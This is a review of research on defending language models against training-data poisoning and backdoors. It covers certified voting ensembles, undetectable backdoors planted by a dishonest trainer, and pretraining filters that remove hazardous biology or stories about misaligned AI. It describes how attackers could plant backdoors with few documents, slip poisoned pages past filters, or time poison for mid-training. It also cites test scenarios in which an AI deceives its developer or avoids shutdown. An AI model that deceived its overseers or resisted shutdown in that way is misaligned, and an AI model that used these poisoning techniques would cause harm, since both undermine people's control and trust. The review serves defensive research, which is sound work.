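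The conjecture concerns poisoning by an attacker who knows how clean data is distributed and can both add and remove examples. Wang and colleagues proved it for three simplified classification tasks. In one, the learner has to memorise unrelated facts. If a million examples cover 100,000 facts, each fact appears about ten times. A learner needs on the order of 100,000 examples to see a particular fact, and an attacker can falsify it with on the order of ten changes. In this setting, a fact that few documents mention is easy to falsify, however large the corpus is.

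If the conjecture is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence. The developer can make each part just large enough for its classifier to learn the task. This gives about N/n classifiers, and the number of poisoned examples the certificate covers is a fixed fraction of that. To improve the certificate, the developer then has to learn the task from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on altered copies of the images in each part. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples they could certify on the photographs and more than tripled it on the traffic signs.

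The conjecture may overestimate an attacker's ability to damage many answers at once. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture allows a different set of poison for each test input, while a real attacker has to use one set for all of them.

### Certificates for generated text

A pretrained language model can learn a new task from relatively few examples, so it is well suited to voting. But it generates text one token at a time, and each token affects the ones that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to text generation. In the basic version, all the models vote on the next token, add the winner to the text and vote again. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

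Two properties can be certified. Stability means that the attacker can't change any token in the passage. Validity means that the attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful output. In advice about cleaning a kitchen, changing the opening "You" to "To" would break stability but do no harm. Validity is meant to rule out dangerous outputs, such as a suggestion to mix bleach with ammonia.

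Validity can be much easier to guarantee than stability, because a harmful token with few votes has to overtake every other token. Suppose 48 models vote for one harmless token, 42 for another and 10 for a harmful one. Changing three votes can tie the two harmless tokens, so the stability certificate covers only two examples. To put the harmful token first, the attacker has to take votes from both harmless tokens. After 23 changes, the harmful token has at most 33 votes, and at least one harmless token still has at least 34. The validity certificate therefore covers 23 examples.

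Ghitu and Wicker's largest test was on an agent, a language model that acts by calling outside tools. They divided 50,000 examples of calls to 150 tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. With 500 models voting, the maximum is about 250, so the vote must have been almost unanimous on many requests.

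The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so we can't tell how much splitting the data reduced accuracy. Since a third of the ensemble's choices were wrong, some of the certificates probably apply to wrong answers.

Running the 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. A company could restore the speed by running them all at once, but it would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

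For preference data, Ghitu and Wicker trained three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters with DPO, using 20 parts of Anthropic's dataset. With 20 votes, a certificate can't cover more than nine changes, far fewer than the 212 to 2,127 poisoned pairs in the attacks on preference data. With ordinary voting, the opening certified to stay the same averaged about six tokens against one change and at most half a token against nine.

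The validity certificates were stronger. Against nine changes, they ruled out the chosen harmful answer for an average of eight or nine tokens. Certifying 100 prompts together raised this to between 21 and 23 tokens, because the same nine examples usually can't change the vote on every prompt at once. A certificate for a single prompt assumes that the attacker aims all the poison at that prompt.

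The paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO. The evidence is weak, because the supervised experiment had 500 parts and the DPO experiments only 20. The tasks also differed, and choosing a tool leaves much less room for disagreement than writing an open-ended answer.

### A measured benefit beyond the certificate

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the 20-part ensemble against the PoisonBench backdoor attack, with two companies, a politician and a political topic as the targets. About 10% of the preference data was poisoned. In all 24 comparisons, the attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model, and never more than 6% of the time. In the two cases where a single model was most vulnerable for its type, the ensemble reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% and from 40.5% to 2.9%.

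No certificate explains this result, because the proof covers at most nine changes and, with 10% of the data poisoned, every part probably contained a lot of poison. One possible reason for the result is that each model in the ensemble trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so learned less from the poison. It may have learned less from the honest preferences too, but the test measured only how often the models mentioned the target. The attacker also didn't try to adapt to the vote.

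All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 models in the tool experiment began as copies of one pretrained model. If that model already had a backdoor, all 500 could inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer, and the unanimous vote would look safe. To protect against poisoned pretraining data in the same way, the developer would have to pretrain every model separately.

### When the attacker can change only labels

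Certificates can cover more poison if the attacker has less freedom. For example, an annotator who only chooses between existing answers can change labels but not text. In Levine and Feizi's version for label-only attacks, every classifier learns general features from all the training images without their labels, then learns from the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, the vote on the small photographs was 89.0% accurate, and half the test images were classified correctly with a guarantee that changing up to 392 labels would not alter the result.

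The ordinary vote count assumes that a single changed label can flip a classifier's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) first calculates how many changed labels each classifier can withstand, then combines the votes. Suppose that ten classifiers agree and that flipping any one of them takes 60 changed labels. An attacker has to flip five of them even to force a tie, which takes 300 changed labels, whereas the ordinary count assumes that five could be enough.

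On the small photographs, this method with ten parts certified the median image against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older method did with 1,000 parts. So a developer may not need hundreds of models to get a strong certificate against changed labels.

The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model that mathematicians can analyse. Mohgaonkar and colleagues can also combine weaker certificates for networks of ordinary size. Both methods assume that the attacker can change only the labels, so they would not cover Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who also writes the requests. They fit better if the developer has different people write the requests and do the labelling. However, these certificates are for classifiers, and nobody in these experiments applied them to a chatbot.

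### Certificates for a single model

Two related methods try to avoid ensembles. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows a training run step by step and calculates a range that must contain every parameter value the allowed poison could produce. If all models within that range give the same answer, no allowed attack can change it. The guarantee is valid but conservative, because the range also includes many models that no attack could produce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that bounds of this kind can become too wide to be useful after a few training steps.

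*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this slack by writing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack, and therefore the exact limit on the damage. The proof applies to one fixed starting point for the model and one fixed order of the training data, and the researchers achieved exact results only for small linear models.

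### Why detection needs assumptions

These guarantees don't require anyone to identify the poison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that identifying it is impossible in general, because a trigger is a feature that predicts a label, like any other. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection, and models trained on it became more likely to classify pictures containing hats as cats. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labeled.

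An attacker may not need to change the data. A model trained on the original collection can label a picture of something else "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to it. A filter that looks only at the examples has no general way to tell whether such a pattern came from an attacker or from the photographers' habits.

The argument about poisoned data rests on examples rather than a formal impossibility proof. Under this argument, detection can work when the defender makes an assumption about the data or the attack, so the practical question is whether an attacker can break that assumption. Outlier filters assume that poisoned data looks different from clean data inside the model. Other defences assume that a trigger is small, or that learning it makes the model less accurate on clean data.

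Khaddaj and colleagues include voting in this list. The separate classifiers are accurate only if useful patterns appear in more examples than the attacker controls, and many real patterns are rare. If this assumption fails, however, the certificate becomes small or the vote becomes inaccurate, and the developer can see either problem. A filter whose assumption fails may instead miss the poison.

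One proposed filter assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's predictions. Under this assumption, and another about how accurately the effect of each example can be estimated, the solution to an optimisation problem provably identifies exactly the poisoned examples. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so the filter uses an approximation.

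The filter worked well in eight tests on the small photographs. In one, a trigger had cut accuracy to 19.9%, and retraining on the filtered data restored it to 85.1%. Activation clustering and SPECTRE left it at about 20%. But estimating the effects took 100,000 training runs for each test. The assumption also failed at first in one test, because the dataset contained so much poison that a little more made no difference. The researchers corrected this by using smaller samples, but they found the problem by checking images they knew were poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

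An attacker who knows the assumption could also choose a backdoor that is weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to remove the attacker's instead. That is reasonable as a definition of a backdoor, but a developer would still want to remove the attacker's if it did enough damage.

### Backdoors from a dishonest trainer

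*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable. The attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a client, and the training data can be clean.

The first result applies to any classifier. The trainer adds a check that responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the trainer's secret key. A client who can only submit inputs and see the answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). A client who can inspect the classifier's code may still notice the check.

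The second result covers a client who can see everything, including the parameters and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network with random first layers. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, finding the backdoor would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For the other, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

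A training data filter can't stop this attack because the data isn't poisoned. The client could instead supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly. Such a proof would not help an honest developer whose data is poisoned, since it would only confirm that the developer ran the algorithm correctly on that data.

Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning would probably not produce backdoors this well hidden, because spectral filters can detect it. Later attacks evaded those filters, which weakens this argument. But evading the known filters is far from proving that no practical filter could work, and Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems don't settle that question for poisoned data.

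### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Its method comes from an old way of correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose that a program adds and subtracts whole numbers up to some limit, starting again from zero when it passes the limit, and that it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

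x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The program computes the two brackets and then adds the results, which makes three requests. Each request is random, so at least one of the three goes wrong in at most about 45% of attempts. The user repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right. An attacker who planted a wrong answer for one particular pair gains little, because the program almost never receives that pair.

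Similar methods provably work on machine-learning models when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial function of the input. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the methods can produce an entire clean model. The proofs concern a dishonest trainer, but they assume only things about the model that the user can check, such as its average accuracy. They should therefore also cover an honestly trained model that picked up a backdoor from poisoned data.

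The assumptions instead concern the task. The 2024 paper shows that some are unavoidable, because no such method can work for every distribution of data. An attacker who knows the method can't break these assumptions, since the correct answers don't depend on the model. But the user has to know what kind of function the correct answers follow, and no such function is known for the answers people want from a chatbot.

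## Filtering pretraining data for safety

Developers can't cancel out what a chatbot has learned in the way Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because nobody knows a simple formula for its correct answers. Some developers instead use safety filtering, which removes text from the pretraining data so that the model never acquires a dangerous ability or tendency. Some filters remove hazardous knowledge, such as research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Others remove text that portrays AI systems as deceptive or power-seeking, since a model trained on a lot of it may learn to behave that way.

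The people who write the text that safety filters target are mostly scientists, journalists and novelists who did not intend to influence a model. The danger arises when, for instance, someone asks the finished model for help with a weapon. Developers can train a model to refuse, but once they publish its weights, anyone can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Removing the refusals should help an attacker less if filtering kept the model from learning the answer.

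### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the corpus. It passed the rest to a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

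The researchers trained one model on data filtered with the list of terms alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus. For another model, they added the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. In that stage, filtering with the classifier removed 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% without it.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall.

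The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous documents. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. They also did not regain the knowledge when fine-tuned on harmless encyclopedia text. That same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

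Ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could run more. In the 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such an attacker would run short of good data before computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the hazardous text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

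A model that can search the web may find what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. This argument is weaker if the model is much better than its user at finding the right papers and working out how they fit together.

### Smaller effects at Anthropic and Moonshot

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, did best on these documents, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. It was too expensive to run over a whole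 corpus, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The unfiltered model scored close to chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the result may not carry over to a model that knows much more.

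Chen and colleagues also added the Sonnet classifier as a second step, but a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous test than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ from the ones a language model wrote for the comparison. The classifiers' test scores did not predict how well the filter would work, even though nobody was trying to fool it.

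In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried something similar to reduce a model's hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model, trained without cyberattack material, solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with it. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

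This was only a partial test of pretraining filtering. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with a lot of further training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security data from mid-training, a late stage that uses selected text, and from reinforcement learning. The new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The further training raised the score by 48 points and would have raised it by 57 with the security data included, so removing that data reduced the gain by about a sixth.

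Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. The company kept its general coding data, and a model good at understanding and repairing programs has most of the skills it needs to attack them.

An outside test found that the released model was still very capable. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first model with public weights to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that exceeded the strongest hacking ability already available. Matching a model released months earlier is consistent with that aim.

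### Removing stories about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text about AI affects a model's tendencies. It used models the same size as those of O'Brien and colleagues and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developer or avoiding shutdown. A filter based on lists of terms removed general discussion of AI and stories about hostile non-human minds, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Other models were trained on all the ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems that behaved badly or well, with the artificial documents supplying about 1% of the training tokens.

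| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The artificial documents described situations like those in the article questions but unlike those in the textbook questions. The good examples helped with both sets, while the bad examples had a small effect on one and none on the other.

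Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The benefit lasted through instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The researchers tested small models on two-option questions and had the resources for only one training run per dataset. But the results fit a distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and tendencies. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They argue that a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing anything precise, while a scientific fact comes from a small set of documents that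 a filter can remove. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, and the filtered model had seen almost no text like that.

### Someone with the model and someone with a website

An adversary who has the finished model may try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or giving it text that contains that knowledge. Another may write web documents before training begins, hoping the filter will keep them. O'Brien and colleagues' tampering tests are good evidence about the first kind of adversary, but they don't measure how often the filter catches documents written to get past it.

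None of these projects tested such documents. O'Brien and colleagues only tested attacks that began after pretraining. Chen and colleagues left even the fine-tuning attack to future work, and Moonshot's published comparison only measured the effect of removing ordinary security data. Tice and colleagues came closest by adding documents about badly behaved AI, but the data they added them to was unfiltered, so the documents never had to pass a filter.

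A person who already knows how to make a weapon would gain little by writing such documents to teach a future model, and could fine-tune an existing one much sooner. A group that wanted to spread the knowledge widely might still write them, as might people who want AI systems to misbehave. The developer of Poison Fountain has shown that some people will work for months to damage models they will never use.

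People who aren't trying to evade a filter can also get past it by writing in other languages, using local jargon or coining new names after the developer has fixed the list of terms. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, documents with fewer than two listed terms never reach the classifier, so a better classifier would keep more harmless documents in the training data but could not catch harmful ones that the list had missed.

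### How many misses each goal can tolerate

An attacker can implant a backdoor with as few as 250 documents, so a filter meant to stop one has to catch almost all of the poisoned documents. Broad knowledge of a scientific field probably takes far more text to learn. If so, a filter that misses some of that text could still keep the model from learning much about the field.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this. They varied their filter's strictness and got different trade-offs between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful abilities. But they did not report how much hazardous text got through at each setting, and even their unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack offers some indirect evidence. It trained the models twice on 24,453 documents about the forbidden subject, about a hundred times as many as the backdoor needed.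 The filtered models still resisted the attack, which supports the idea that a filter that misses some documents can still help keep a model from gaining broad knowledge of a subject.

The support is limited because the models were fine-tuned on little text compared with what the filter had removed. The filter took out 8.4% of the documents in the 500-billion-token main corpus, or about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length. The fine-tuning data came to less than 1% of that. A filter that missed 5% of the same text would let through about 2.1 billion tokens, seven times the amount used in fine-tuning. Much of that text would be harmless biology, so the dangerous part would be smaller, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

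Tice and colleagues found that documents added near the end of pretraining changed the model's choices more than documents spread throughout. If timing affects knowledge in the same way, hazardous pages scattered across a pretraining corpus would teach the model less than the same pages in a fine-tuning run.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters let more biology through than the other, and models trained with either filter resisted tampering. The classifier had judged the extra documents safe, so the comparison mainly shows that a developer can keep more ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues' failed second step suggests that the choice of documents can matter as well as their number.

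Some dangerous knowledge is narrow. Suppose a crucial step in a process appears on only 40 pages and the filter misses 10% of them. A model might or might not learn the step from the four pages that remain, but an agent with web search needs to find only one page. Learning the step would barely change the model's score on a test with hundreds of questions about the whole field, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks any particular fact.

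Missed documents seem to matter least when a filter targets a broad tendency in a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues added about 7.4 million documents about badly behaved AI to the training data, an average of 2,780 for each of 2,671 questions, and misaligned choices on those questions rose by only six percentage points. After instruction tuning and preference training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

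An attacker with access to the right stage of training could do better than this. Tice and colleagues found that some ways of adding bad examples late in pretraining did cause a lasting increase. Someone who only posts on the web can't choose when a model trains on a page, but developers draw mid-training data from sources they consider especially good, so poison in one of those sources would reach the model at a more sensitive point. A backdoor that caused misaligned behaviour only after a trigger might need far fewer than 7.4 million documents.

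### Traits without a topic

Safety filters usually screen documents by topic, and sometimes by tone. Tice and colleagues' filter, for example, looked for text that described non-human minds in negative terms. The Phantom Transfer experiment showed that ordinary-looking answers can carry a preference without any mention of it. A filter of this kind could therefore remove every story about a deceptive AI and still let a tendency through in text about cooking or grammar.

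The problem could also come from the developer's own data. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write their artificial documents, and a developer who adds such documents to encourage good behaviour might also pass on an unrelated habit of those models. The risk is probably small when the documents make up only 1% of the training data, since Phantom Transfer without a trigger depended on a large share of poisoned examples. Using several models should also weaken the influence of any one of them, unless they all share the habit.

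Hidden transfer is a smaller threat to filters for hazardous knowledge than to filters for loyalties. In the experiments, student models picked up favourite animals, political preferences and a habit of answering in German, all of which they could already express. No student learned a detailed procedure it did not already know. Developers therefore have better reason to rely on a topic filter to keep out facts than to control a model's loyalties. For loyalties, it also matters who or what wrote the data.

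### One layer among several

O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other because circuit breaking can stop a model from using hazardous text in its context, while filtering holds up better against fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private can also check requests and answers. It could store the removed documents in a separate database and let the model consult them only for trusted users, such as biologists. A developer that publishes its weights can't enforce either measure on other people's computers, so it has to rely more on the filter.

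Developers have said little about their own filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the documentation for an open-weight OpenAI model, which mentions filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues found similar statements from several other developers in 2025. None gave precise details of what the filter removed, how much it removed or how the company judged its success. Chen and colleagues give more information about Anthropic's experiment, but not the share of text removed.

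NIST warns that poisoned data can be hard to find in a large corpus. A filter for hazardous biology has an easier task when honest authors use the usual terms, but it would face the same difficulty with an author who wanted to evade it.

### What to publish

Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. A better reason for secrecy is that an attacker with a copy of the filter can test a document before posting it. But outsiders can't check a filter they know nothing about, and other developers need to hear about results like Chen and colleagues' failed second step.

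Publishing different parts of the work helps different attackers. The documents a filter removed would be most useful to someone who wants to fine-tune a model and may lack good data. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld those documents. The trained classifier and its exact threshold would be more useful to someone writing web pages to get past the filter. A good classifier can also help people find dangerous text, which is another reason to keep it private.

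A developer could reasonably publish its method, the share of text removed and the results with and without the filter, as Moonshot partly did, while keeping its term list and classifier private. This would give outsiders something to evaluate without letting them test documents against the real filter. Once the model is available, they could still learn a little about the filter by finding out which subjects the model can't answer questions about. But they would need a new model to find out whether a particular page had got through, and the developer could change the filter before training that model.
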